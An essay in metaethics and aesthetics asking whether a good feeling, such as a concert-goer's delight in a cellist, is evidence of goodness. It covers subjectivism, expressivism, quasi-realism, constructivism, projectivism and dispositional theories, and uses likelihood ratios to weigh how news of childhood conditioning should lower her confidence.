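# Can the feeling that something is good be evidence that it is good?

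## What feeling good is, and what would make it evidence

People judge many things, such as a piece of music, an old friendship or the end of a headache, to be good partly because they feel good. Some philosophers think that feelings create whatever value there is, while others think that value exists independently of feelings, which may or may not be able to detect it. This dispute belongs mainly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value judgments mean, what could make them true and how anyone could know them. Much of the best work on it, though, comes from aesthetics and the philosophy of emotion. Part of the dispute is about evidence, specifically whether feeling that something is good gives a person a reason to believe that it is.

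A woman who grew up among cellists hears a cello performance, finds it wonderful, and believes because of that feeling that it was good. Afterwards her brother reminds her that when she was a child, the adults praised her whenever she enjoyed this kind of music. Her enjoyment does not fade, and nobody has found a fault in the playing, but she may start to wonder whether she would have felt the same about any cellist. Her feeling may be a product of conditioning, which is the shaping of a feeling by repetition, association, reward or upbringing.

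### Three things called "feeling good"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* describes an inclusive sense of "pleasure" that covers "all our feeling good, or happy". That sense includes at least three states, and the woman in the concert hall could be in any of them.

A woman listening to a cellist might have a pleasant sensation, such as a shiver down the back when the low notes enter. Such sensations have a valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant, but like the pleasant feeling of a warm bath, they need not be about anything. She might instead feel an emotion directed at an object, such as admiration for the cellist's phrasing. It makes sense to ask whether the phrasing deserves her admiration, but that question doesn't apply to a mere sensation. Or she might be drawn to the music, so that she wants it to go on and buys a ticket for the next night. People are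 sometimes drawn to things they neither enjoy nor admire, as when they finish a bag of stale crisps.

The three usually occur together, which is probably why we use one phrase for all of them. Philosophers have argued about which of them pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure describes two philosophers who reject the view, which can seem obvious, that pleasure is a simple feeling known directly in experience. Gilbert Ryle maintained in 1949 that pleasure is never an episode of conscious experience, and Fred Feldman holds that it is purely an attitude towards a proposition and that feeling is not essential to it. On Feldman's view, the woman is pleased *that* the cellist plays as he does, much as she might believe or hope that he does.

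Whether a good feeling can be evidence depends on which kind of feeling it is. A bare sensation has no object, so by itself it supports a belief about the cellist no more than a belief about the wine the woman drank at the interval. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Elizabeth Anscombe raised a related doubt against utilitarians, arguing that the bare felt pleasure of a moment, unmediated by thought, could not ground an account of the good. Admiration is a better candidate because it is already directed at the thing the belief is about. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Experience* (2023) describes philosophers who want to explain how an object could deserve pleasure, and who therefore treat the pleasure as a kind of liking and not merely as a tone that colours experience. A liking can suit its object or fail to. Being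 drawn to the music most directly shows what the woman wants, and it takes a further argument to conclude that what she wants is good.

### The experience and its object

Her feeling might support either of two claims. One is that her experience was good, the other that the performance was.

Suppose someone had slipped her a drug that made a dull performance feel exactly like this one. Her evening would have been just as pleasant, but the playing would have been no better. The example comes from a debate about aesthetic hedonism, the view that things have aesthetic value because experiencing them gives pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* describes the critics' objection that, on this view, a drug could supply the same value as a work of art by inducing the same experience. Hedonists usually reply that no drug could do this, because the experience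 of a particular work is inseparable from that work. Even if they are right, a person can have a valuable experience that is not an experience of value.

The news about her childhood casts doubt on her claim about the performance, but it seems not to affect her claim about her experience. She has no reason to doubt that she enjoyed herself, and if enjoyment is good, hers was good whatever caused it. She could also make a weaker claim about the performance, that it has the power to please her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic experience says that a person's pleasure in an object indisputably shows the object's power to please, but that it is often disputable whether the pleasure shows the object's beauty or value. The first part is slightly too strong, since in the drug case the power to please belongs to the drug. But the distinction is right, and a great deal of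 bad reasoning about taste consists in inferring merit from the power to please.

The philosopher James Shelley argues against the view that only the experience matters, so nobody should care whether the performance was actually good. Suppose an ill-informed reader overrates *The Da Vinci Code* and enjoys it more than she would if she read it well. If she wanted only pleasure, she would have a reason to stay ill-informed. Yet readers generally take themselves to have a reason to see a book's merits correctly, which suggests that they want something besides pleasure. Hedonists have answered him, and the argument is not conclusive, but it fits the concert-goer, who is bothered even though her pleasure is intact.

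### Good in which sense

How well a feeling can support the claim that something is good depends on what "good" means, and two distinctions between its meanings are easy to confuse.

The first is between value realism and subjectivism. Value realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, and stricter versions add "whatever anyone feels". Tappolet and Rossi (2015) use a strict version in *What is value?*, but make an exception for cases where the thing being evaluated is itself psychological. This exception matters for pleasure and pain. A pain exists only if someone feels it, but its badness might not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Subjectivists think that what is good depends on the feelings, desires or attitudes of some person or group. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in 1651, writing that a man calls whatever he desires good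 and that there is "nothing simply and absolutely so".

If Hobbes is right, the woman who loved the performance and the neighbour who sat through it bored do not contradict each other, because the performance is good relative to her but not to him. Realists count this against subjectivism, since the two seem to disagree about the cellist and one of them could seemingly be wrong. Subjectivists reply that disagreement about value is wide and stubborn, and that people have no method for settling it comparable to those of science. Constructivists look for a position in between. On one version, what makes something good is that fully informed and impartial observers would approve of it.

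Realists, who hold that goodness exists independently of human beings, also have to explain how human feelings came to match it, other than by coincidence. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that detecting such values would take a special faculty, unlike our ordinary ways of knowing things. Subjectivists avoid this problem by making the value depend on the feeling, but then it is unclear whether the feeling is evidence of the value at all.

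The second distinction is between what is good for someone and what is good as such, or "good simpliciter". The concert may have been good for the woman because it lifted her out of a bad week. Saying that it is good, full stop, that the concert took place is a different claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) also identifies a use of "good" that grades a thing as a member of its kind, as in "a good knife" or "a good thief", and "a good performance" fits most naturally there. Philosophers disagree about which use is basic. Philippa Foot argued that "good simpliciter" can be understood as shorthand for what is good for some unmentioned person, and Richard Kraut claims that nothing can be good without being good for someone. G. E. Moore, by contrast, struggled to make sense of "good for" except as a good thing in someone's possession. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*,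 finds the conceptual arguments illuminating but not decisive.

Whether something is good for a person is a separate question from whether anyone thinks it is good. Sleep can be good for a man who resents it, and a realist can accept that. If enjoyment benefits people, then the woman's enjoyment is already a benefit to her, but a conclusion about what is good as such, or about the quality of the playing, needs a further step.

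### The likelihood ratio

Let V be the claim that the performance is good, and let F be the fact that the woman finds it wonderful. P(V) is the probability of V, and P(V|F) is the probability of V given F. On the standard probabilistic account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) sets out, F is evidence for V if and only if P(V|F) is greater than P(V). There is an equivalent test that is usually easier to apply. F supports V when F is likelier if V is true than if V is false:

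P(F|V) > P(F|not-V)

We can use Bayes' theorem to show why the two tests agree. Since P(V|F) = P(V) × P(F|V)/P(F), F raises the probability of V exactly when P(F|V) is greater than P(F). P(F) is a weighted average of P(F|V) and P(F|not-V), with weights P(V) and P(not-V). So as long as V is neither certain nor impossible, P(F|V) is greater than P(F) exactly when it is greater than P(F|not-V).

Dividing one side of the test by the other gives the likelihood ratio, P(F|V)/P(F|not-V). It connects the odds on V before and after the feeling:

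P(V|F) / P(not-V|F) = [P(F|V) / P(F|not-V)] × [P(V) / P(not-V)]

A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the performance was good, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, which means the feeling gives no support. The strength of the feeling does not by itself determine the ratio. If bad cello playing would have been just as likely to overwhelm the woman as good playing, then being overwhelmed gives her no reason to think the playing was good.

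The ratio has limits as a measure of evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking formulated a "law of likelihood", by which data support one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that he came to doubt that a ratio of a given size means the same strength of evidence in every application. Peter Achinstein has objected to the probabilistic account itself. The news that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz went swimming raises the probability that he has just drowned, but it is hardly evidence that he has. So a feeling with a ratio slightly above 1 may not count as evidence, and a feeling with a ratio of 1 or less has a much weaker claim.

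A person can also have a reliable sign of something without being able to use it. Koplik spots, which appear inside the mouth, were a sign of measles long before any doctor knew it, but someone who saw them without knowing of the connection would have had no reason to conclude that the patient had measles. The woman's delight might likewise be a reliable sign of good playing without her knowing it. Does she have to establish that it is reliable before she may rely on it?

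### Immediate justification and defeat

Many philosophers think that ordinary perception can justify a belief without a prior check that the senses are reliable. A man sees a red wall and believes that it is red. He does not first check that his eyes work and then infer the colour. On this view he has immediate justification, which is support that does not come through another belief. James Pryor popularised this position, called dogmatism, in 2000. The entry *Dogmatism* describes it as the view that a perceptual experience can give at least some immediate justification for believing what it presents, and that this justification is only prima facie, meaning that further information can take it away.

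Dogmatists disagree about how far this extends. Matthew McGrath describes moderates who allow it for some beliefs about colours and shapes but not for beliefs about what kind of thing an object is. Anyone who accepts that limit is unlikely to allow it for beliefs about goodness. The claim that the woman's delight immediately justifies her belief about the performance is therefore fairly bold and needs its own defence.

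Suppose someone tells the man that a red lamp is shining on the wall, so that it would look red even if it were white. Kelp uses an example of this kind in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* to explain an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the force of a piece of evidence without showing that the conclusion is false. The wall may still be red. A rebutting defeater would give the man a reason to think the wall is some other colour, as a photograph of it in daylight might. For the concert-goer, a recording full of wrong notes would be a rebutting defeater. The news about the praise has no bearing on the notes, so if it is a defeater, it is an undercutting one.

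Once the man knows about the lamp, the red look is as probable on a white wall as on a red one, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. But a green wall under a pure red lamp would look nearly black, so the red look still counts against green. Defeat can be partial, and McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* counts a reduction in support as defeat, as well as a complete loss. Similarly, praise in childhood might explain why the woman likes cello music at all, yet leave her able to hear that one cellist plays better than another. It might also have made her unable to hear the difference. Knowing only that her delight has a cause doesn't tell us which happened, since the look of a red wall in daylight has a cause too.

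Her brother could also be making the story up. Most philosophers, including Kelp, think that a misleading defeater still defeats, so a man who has good reason to believe there is a red lamp loses his justification even if there is no lamp. If he later finds out that his informant lied, he gets it back, and the same goes for the woman.

How the story about the praise should affect her confidence depends on what the goodness of a performance is and how feeling relates to it. There are five main accounts. Subjectivists and expressivists treat feeling as the source of value, so that either her delight makes the performance good or her calling it good expresses her delight. In both cases, there is no further fact for the delight to indicate. On a second account, the performance is good if it has the power to please listeners under the right conditions. On a third, it is good if it deserves delight,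 whether or not anyone in the hall is delighted. Perceptual theorists of emotion think that her admiration presents the performance as good in something like the way that sight presents the wall as red. Finally, some philosophers hold that pleasure is itself good and pain itself bad, so that when she attends to her own pleasure, she is directly aware of something good, whether or not the cellist's performance is good.

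## Feelings as the source of value, not a sign of it

David Hume gave the idea that value comes from feeling its most famous image in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wrote that reason shows us objects as they really are, whereas taste has a productive power, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". On this view, when the woman finds the cello performance wonderful, her feeling makes it good rather than detecting a goodness it already had.

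Hume's main argument is that we can list all the facts about an object or an act without finding its beauty or wrongness among them. Euclid explained all the properties of the circle without mentioning its beauty, and an architect can describe the cornice, frieze and base of a pillar without finding beauty in any of them. Hume concludes that beauty is an effect the figure has on a mind built to enjoy it, and that without such a mind there is only a figure with certain dimensions. He thinks wrongdoing is similar. Ingratitude consists of one person's kindness and another's ill will, but the wrong can't lie in the contrast between them, since a man who returns kindness for ill will presents the same contrast and deserves praise. Once we know all the facts of a case, Hume says, there is nothing left to work out by reasoning, and what remains is to feel approval or blame.

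A realist can answer that Euclid's silence about beauty shows only that beauty isn't a geometrical property. That seems right, but the realist then has to say what other kind of property beauty is and how anyone detects it. A full description of the recital would cover pitch, timing and the pressure of the bow. It's hard to see what else someone who knew all that would need to find out in order to hear that the playing was good.

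Hume also argued from motivation. If a man is asked why he exercises, he may say that he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) sets out a similar modern argument. Moral judgments move people to act, at least to some extent. Beliefs about how things are do not move anyone on their own. For example, a driver who believes her car works will drop the belief when it fails to start, whereas a driver who wants it to work will call a mechanic. So moral judgments must consist at least partly of something more like wanting than believing. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, reject the claim that beliefs alone cannot move people, and hold that simply seeing a reason to act can explain why a person acts.

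### "I approve of it"

The simplest way to turn Hume's picture into a theory of what value words mean is to say that "x is good" means "I approve of x". On this theory, when the woman says that the performance was good, her claim is about herself and not about the cellist. Her delight is very strong evidence for that claim. She would hardly feel it about a performance she did not approve of, so the likelihood ratio is very high.

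G. E. Moore objected in 1912 that this theory makes moral disagreement impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains, one person's report that he approves of something and another's report that she disapproves of it can both be true. Suppose Ann says that eating people is wrong and Beth, a cannibal, says that it isn't. If each is describing her own attitude, they don't contradict each other, and Beth could even say, "What Ann says is true, but eating people is not wrong." Gilbert Harman replies that speakers who call something wrong presuppose that their hearers share their standards, and can then disagree about what those standards imply. This accounts for some arguments between friends, but not for disagreements between people who have never met or who, like Ann and Beth, don't share standards.

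The other classic objection is that the theory makes it too hard to be wrong about what is good. If the woman approves of the performance, what she says is true, so she can be sincerely wrong only by misreading her own feelings. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), pointed out that a man who admits he sometimes approves of bad things does not contradict himself. Defining "good" as what people generally approve of doesn't help, because it is equally consistent to say that some of those things are not good.

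### Expressing a feeling without reporting it

Ayer's alternative was emotivism, the earliest form of expressivism. He thought that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money" and adds only what a tone of horror would. The speaker shows disapproval without reporting it, just as people can show boredom through tone and gestures while talking about something else. A yawn shows boredom without being true or false, unlike the statement "I am bored".

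On this view, the woman's delight cannot be evidence that the performance was good, because evidence raises the probability of a proposition, and "the performance was good" does not express one.

Ayer avoided the objection about error, but only by saying that nobody is right or wrong, where the subjectivist had made every sincere speaker right. He admitted that he did not escape Moore's objection. If "thrift is a virtue" and "thrift is a vice" express no propositions, they can't express incompatible ones. Ayer accepted this and claimed that people never really dispute about value. He thought they dispute facts about motives, effects and circumstances, hoping that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to feel as they do. When that fails, he said, they resort to abuse. This describes a good deal of music criticism, which tries to get someone to notice what they had missed. It is harder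 to accept that two listeners who have noticed all the same things, and still differ about the performance, have nothing left to disagree about.

Charles Stevenson gave Moore a better answer, which was that two people can disagree in attitude, by wanting things that cannot both happen, even if neither has said anything false. If the woman wants the hall to invite the cellist back and her bored neighbour wants it never to hire him again, one of them will be disappointed. Stevenson had another reason for not treating value judgments as reports. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he required that science alone should not be able to verify that something is good. If "good" meant "approved of", by the speaker or by the majority, a psychologist could settle every question of value with a well-designed questionnaire. Yet a person can learn that most people approve of something without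 becoming more inclined to favour it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore at first conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he later returned to his own view and said he could not imagine what had induced him to consider leaving it. Subjectivists have since borrowed the idea of disagreement in attitude, arguing that Ann and Beth still disagree if Ann's disapproval of cannibalism and Beth's approval of it involve desires that cannot both be satisfied. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists about normative properties can likewise borrow from expressivism to answer the charge of relativism, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If such borrowing works, Moore's objection gives less reason than it once seemed to for thinking that moral judgments express attitudes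 rather than report them.

### Quasi-realism and the fear of being wrong

Someone who calls a performance good usually thinks that she could be mistaken, but on Ayer's view there is nothing for her to be mistaken about. With his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to recover talk of truth and error while still holding that value judgments express attitudes. Truth is easier to recover than error, because for Blackburn, calling an ethical view true just reaffirms it. Calling it objectively true adds that its truth doesn't vary with what people think, which he regards as another ethical view. For example, someone who says that cruelty would be bad even if everybody enjoyed it is expressing disapproval of cruelty, including the cruelty of people who enjoy it.

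Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that this leaves error unexplained. If the woman thinks the performance was good, she may now add that it is true that it was good, but that only repeats what she already thinks. She still has no way to understand the thought that she might be wrong.

Blackburn's answer starts from qualities he admires in anyone who makes judgments, namely information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people hold bad opinions because they lack some of these, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when I worry that I am wrong, I am worrying that my opinion would not survive if I improved in these respects. The woman might wonder whether she would still admire the cellist's phrasing after hearing ten other people play the same piece.

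Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this account fails for the deepest mistakes. A belief is stable if no change that its holder would count as an improvement would lead her to give it up. Suppose that Ann's belief that cannibalism is wrong is stable, and so is Beth's belief that it is not. On Blackburn's account, Ann's fear that she is mistaken is a fear that her belief is unstable, so she can't make sense of its being both stable and mistaken. But she can easily think this of Beth's belief, because it conflicts with her own and she therefore considers it false, however stable it is. Beth can reason the same way about Ann. Each must regard herself as immune to a kind of error that the other could make, and Egan used Blackburn's own phrase about smugness to criticize this result.

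Blackburn replied in 2009 that he had never defined moral error. He had only described the state of mind of worrying whether one is in error, and when a theorist asks what moral error itself consists in, he is "not very forthcoming". If he hasn't said that a mistaken judgment is an unstable one, then he hasn't said that Ann's stable judgments must be correct. I do not think this solves his problem. On his account, Ann can still worry that she is wrong only by worrying that she would change her mind, which is as lopsided as the definition would have been.

 

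Sebastian Köhler has argued that Egan's objection comes back for this reason, and later writers have looked for other replies. James Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), imagines a clever but morally alien community in a remote galaxy, and sees no point in declaring them wrong, because he does not have to share a moral life with them. Gamester asks what happens if they come to Earth. He proposes giving one's own outlook no special position, and instead considering where every reasonable outlook, including one's own, would end up after improvement. On this proposal, a judgment is determinately correct if all of them would come to favour it, determinately incorrect if all of them would come to favour its opposite, and otherwise indeterminate.

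Ann can still say that Beth is wrong if Beth's outlook is worse by standards such as how informed and coherent it is. Ann then has a better reason than the fact that her own outlook is hers, which seems to answer the charge of smugness. The drawback is that some questions may have no answer. If the woman and her neighbour listen equally carefully, and no improvement would ever bring them to agree, it is indeterminate whether the performance was good.

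### Street's constructivism

A different way to allow for mistakes is to accept that there are facts about value but hold that people's own attitudes determine them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, attacks realism on evolutionary grounds and sketches a constructivist alternative of this kind. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if and only if, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she has one. She would reach reflective equilibrium by testing her value judgments against one another and revising them until they were coherent.

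As an example of error, Street describes a man who thinks he has a reason to treat people worse because they belong to some "out-group". If that judgment would not survive scrutiny from the standpoint of his other values, it is false, however sincerely he holds it. His own attitudes set the standard, but he can fail to meet it without knowing. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes. Creatures then began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they had recognised value that already existed.

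Since each person has their own standard, Ann and Beth may reach different equilibria. If Beth's cannibalism fits everything else she cares about, she has no reason of this kind to give it up, and Ann is wrong to say she does. Many people will find that hard to accept. Street mentions the view to show what an alternative to realism could look like, but does not defend it in detail.

Under constructivism, the concert-goer's delight can be fallible evidence that the performance is good. She is probably more likely to feel delight if her favourable judgment of the performance would survive in reflective equilibrium than if it would not, because most of her strong reactions fit with the rest of what she values. Her delight also helps to make the performance good, as one of the attitudes from which she starts. Street accepts that people can come to value a thing because they recognise its value,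 as long as that value ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

### Disgust and the case for projection

Hume's picture of gilding and staining is now usually called projectivism, the view that we read our feelings into a world that has no value in itself. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, tells a story on its behalf about how disgust might have evolved. Some of our ancestors happened to feel revulsion at animal waste and rotting carcasses, so they and their children caught fewer infections and more of them survived. The revulsion kept people away more reliably if it felt like the discovery of something disgusting. Natural selection would thus have produced creatures who saw disgustingness all around them, although nothing was disgusting before they felt disgust.

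Johnston doubts that anyone could extend the story to the particular kinds of disgust people feel for different things, let alone to their sense of the banal or the sublime. He also offers a rival story, which he calls Detectivist, in which our ancestors may have survived because they were attuned to the disgusting and so avoided infectious corpses, which are disgusting regardless of how anyone feels about them. He argues that, without further detail, the two stories have the same empirical content, so evolution by itself doesn't favour projection. He thinks people prefer the projectivist story because of three philosophical arguments.

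One argument for projectivism starts from illusion. A man who wrongly finds a stranger wonderful will pursue her just as eagerly as if she were wonderful. His state of mind is the same in both cases, so it seems to explain his behaviour, and her actual merits seem to play no part. Johnston answers that the same reasoning would rule out far more than value. A traveller will walk towards a mirage as readily as towards a lake, but nobody infers that lakes play no part in explaining why people walk to them. Applied consistently, the reasoning would lead to scepticism about the external world. That is a good answer to the argument as it stands, though a projectivist could say that we have other ways of checking for lakes, such as swimming in them, and no comparable way of checking whether someone is wonderful.

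Sensibilities also vary enormously. Vultures are drawn to what revolts us, and since the two species can't both be detecting what is really appealing, the projectivist concludes that neither is. Johnston replies that one environment may have many qualities, and different creatures may be able to sense different ones. Vultures, he suggests, may be detecting something that we "mercifully" cannot. This is plausible for vultures but harder to apply to two people sitting side by side at a concert, one overwhelmed and the other bored. If both are detecting something, it is hard to see how a listener could ever get a performance wrong, which was the problem with simple subjectivism. If only one of them is, Johnston needs a way to tell which.

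The remaining argument is that psychologists can explain what causes our reactions without mentioning value, so we have no reason to believe in it. Johnston thinks that the principle behind this is much too strong, because it would limit reality to whatever is fundamental in explanation. It would also rule out animals, corpses and our ancestors' life among them, which the disgust story depends on. But a projectivist needs only a weaker principle, that we should believe in what appears in some good explanation, fundamental or not. Carcasses and infections easily pass that test. The two stories differ on whether disgustingness does, and Street would say that the infections alone explain our disgust. This argument seems to survive best of the three.

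Johnston adds that debunking in ordinary life is always partial. In his caricature of Freud, a man feels a taboo against mere lust and resolves the conflict by coming to think that the woman he desires is wonderful. This explanation casts doubt on whether she is wonderful but takes her sexual appeal for granted. If someone explains away her sexual appeal too, perhaps by her wealth or her likeness to the man's mother, the new explanation relies on the appeal of those things. The brother's story about the concert-goer has the same form, since it explains her pleasure in the cello by the pleasure of being praised.

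This shows that everyday debunkers don't establish projectivism. It doesn't show that projectivism is false, and Johnston doesn't claim that it does. His positive case rests on the authority that feelings have over what we go on to desire and do. He also notes that Blackburn would not count as a projectivist in Johnston's sense if quasi-realism succeeded, because Blackburn would have earned the right to say that the world contains value.

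### Which feelings to keep

The brother's story threatened to undercut the woman's evidence by suggesting that she would have been delighted whether or not the playing was good. If goodness does not exist apart from attitudes like hers, her delight cannot have failed to detect it in that way. Ayer drew this conclusion about moral upbringing. Some opponents accept all our facts and still disagree with us about morals because they had different "conditioning". We say that their moral sense is distorted, but according to Ayer this means only that their values differ from ours. Street leaves it to scientists to explain where our attitudes came from and is willing to accept whatever they find.

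The woman can still ask whether to keep the attitude. Her brother's story may help her decide, but where the feeling came from matters to her only because of other things she values. Perhaps she cares about listening closely, and after hearing the story she notices that a careless cellist moved her just as much last year. Her delight then fails a standard she accepts, and she may decide to trust it less. Or she may find that it meets her standards, and be glad that her family taught her to enjoy something so early.

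Realists may also face this practical question. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if we know mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, knowing them does not settle what to do.

The woman's standards also have a history. The adults who praised her for enjoying the cello may well have taught her to value close listening too, and she would then be judging one product of her upbringing by another. Blackburn compares this kind of self-examination to standing on one part of a boat while inspecting the rest. A realist will want some assurance that the standards she relies on are connected with the truth. Blackburn and Street think that she can only examine those standards in turn, while relying on others.

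## Value as the power to produce a feeling under the right conditions

Dispositional theories of value give the woman something more definite to be right or wrong about than how well her delight fits her other standards. Their defenders agree with Hume that we have to explain value by feeling, but they make a thing's goodness depend on how people would feel about it in favourable circumstances, which may not be how anyone feels about it now. The general formula is:

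x is good if and only if x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

A disposition is a power that a thing can have without exercising it. A glass in its box is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, and a recording nobody has played yet could be good because it would delight the right listeners. Goodness is then response-dependent, meaning any explanation of it must mention how certain beings respond. But the woman can still be wrong about what is good even if she describes her own feelings perfectly, which simple subjectivism could hardly allow.

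The theory also offers a possible answer to the argument from motivation, which counted against treating value judgments as beliefs. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith explains that a dispositionalist can treat value judgments as beliefs about what one would want under suitable conditions. Someone who believes that she would want to help if she were thinking clearly, but feels no inclination to help, is irrational by her own standards. Smith allows that exhaustion or despair can stop such a belief from motivating someone.

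### The comparison with colour

On a dispositional theory of colour, an apple is red because it would look red to people with working eyes in daylight. It is still red in a dark cupboard. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but isn't, because red light is not the right condition for judging colour. Hume applied the comparison to beauty in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He wrote that we call the look of things in daylight to a healthy eye their true colour, even while allowing colour to be "merely a phantasm of the senses". He also wrote that a man with a fever would not insist that his palate can decide about flavours.

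King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, shows how someone might get from colour to beauty in small steps. Grapefruit is bitter if it would taste bitter under normal conditions. A stew is delicious if eating it under normal conditions would give people pleasure, and a painting is beautiful if looking at it would give them a certain kind of pleasure. King thinks that "delicious" differs from "bitter" in an important way. We can list the conditions for tasting bitterness without evaluative words, for example that the taster has no toothpaste on his tongue. But to find out what is delicious, we seem to need a taster with discernment and good judgment. A great many normal people could also be mistaken about which dishes are delicious, whereas it would be astonishing if they were mistaken about which things are red.

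A dispositionalist has to choose how to describe C. If she includes "good judgment" in the description, she explains one kind of value in terms of another, and King classes her view with theories on which good things merit our feelings. If she uses only descriptive terms, she has to find terms that pick out the right people in the right state. Smith thinks Lewis was right not to rest his dispositional theory on a close analogy with colour.

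### What the formula does to the evidence

Suppose the formula is true, the woman is one of the subjects S, and conditions C hold in the concert hall. Then she will be delighted if and only if the performance is good. If V is the claim that the performance is good and F is her delight, then P(F|V) is 1 and P(F|not-V) is 0, so her delight proves that the performance is good. This is true by definition, so nobody has to discover that delight is a reliable sign of goodness.

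She can still doubt whether C holds. Let c be the probability that it does, and assume that this does not depend on how good the performance is. Let q be the probability that she would be delighted anyway if C did not hold, whatever the quality of the playing. The likelihood ratio is then:

P(F|V) / P(F|not-V) = [c + (1 − c)q] / [(1 − c)q]

With invented values of 0.9 for c and 0.5 for q, the ratio is 19. If she started with even odds, she should now be 95% confident that the performance was good. Her brother then tells her about the praise, and she lowers c to 0.5. The ratio falls to 3 and her confidence to 75%. If she also decides that her upbringing would have made her enjoy almost any cello playing, she might raise q to 0.9, which lowers the ratio to about 2.1 and her confidence to 68%.

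Her brother's story undercuts her evidence because it bears on whether she was listening under the right conditions. To know whether it should worry her, she needs to know what those conditions are, and philosophers have specified them in very different ways.

### Hume's true judges

Hume wanted to reconcile two things most people believe about taste. One is that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object, so arguing about it is pointless. The other is that some preferences are absurd. To Hume, someone who ranks John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, equal to Milton seems as wrong as someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

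Hume's solution is to let only some people's feelings set the standard. R is a feeling of pleasure or approval, and S is the group he calls true judges, whose "joint verdict" is the standard of taste. They have good sense, so they can follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. They have a delicate taste trained by practice, and they have compared many works of the same kind. They are also free from prejudice, so they can set aside a friendship or quarrel with the author. For C, Hume asks for serenity, attention and more than one encounter with the work, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the first encounter.

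He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine that is supposed to be excellent. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen had tasted something that was really in the wine, but not that the wine was good or that a hint of leather makes wine worse. In criticism, Hume's equivalent of the key is a general rule about what pleases people, which he thinks critics can draw from works that have pleased in many countries and ages. If a bad critic accepts the rule in other cases, we can show him that it applies to this one too, and he has to admit that the fault is in him. This works only if he already enjoys the same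 qualities elsewhere, so a man who has never liked any music would have no reason to give way.

On Hume's account, the woman is better placed to judge than most of the audience, because growing up among cellists gave her years of practice and many performances to compare. But the praise may have prejudiced her in favour of the cello. She could test her delicacy by saying where the cellist came in slightly late and then checking a recording. If she is right, the recording supports her much as the key in the barrel supported Hume's wine tasters. Passing this test wouldn't rule out prejudice, though, because she could notice every flaw and be delighted anyway.

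Hume saw that his solution raises the question of how to recognise a true judge. Recognising true judges by their liking for good works would be circular. He replied that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This answer is fair for practice and comparison, which we could measure in hours and numbers of works. It is less convincing for good sense and prejudice, since people who disagree about a work may also disagree about which of them is prejudiced.

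Another of Hume's tests was whether a work keeps pleasing people over time. Prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer has pleased readers in Athens, Rome, Paris and London over two thousand years. This is good evidence that his reputation doesn't rest on a passing fashion or a clique of friends. It is weaker evidence that readers weren't conditioned to admire him, because a curriculum can also last for centuries, and schoolmasters praised Homer to children for much of that time.

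Hume also admitted that his judges would not always agree. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. He thought that when a difference comes from temperament or the customs of a country, and neither side is at fault, "we seek in vain for a standard".

### Lewis and Prinz

In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his part of the symposium, Lewis (1999) gives a more general version. Roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

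By valuing, Lewis means desiring to desire. A thoughtful drug addict may badly want his next dose and hate wanting it, in which case he desires the drug but does not value it. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as completely and vividly as possible what the thing would be like. "We" are the speaker and other people with similar dispositions. Lewis's theory therefore reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, but we can still be wrong about value, since we may be wrong about what we would want to want if we imagined it properly.

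The woman has heard the whole performance from a good seat, so she already has much of the acquaintance Lewis asks for. But his test concerns what she wants to want, rather than her delight, and some people love sentimental music but wish they didn't. She would need to ask whether, with the performance fresh in her mind, she is glad to be someone who wants to hear such playing. If she is, that supports the claim that hearing it is valuable. Learning about the praise might change her answer. On Lewis's view, that effect on her second-order desire is what matters, and showing that her first-order desire had an embarrassing history wouldn't be enough.

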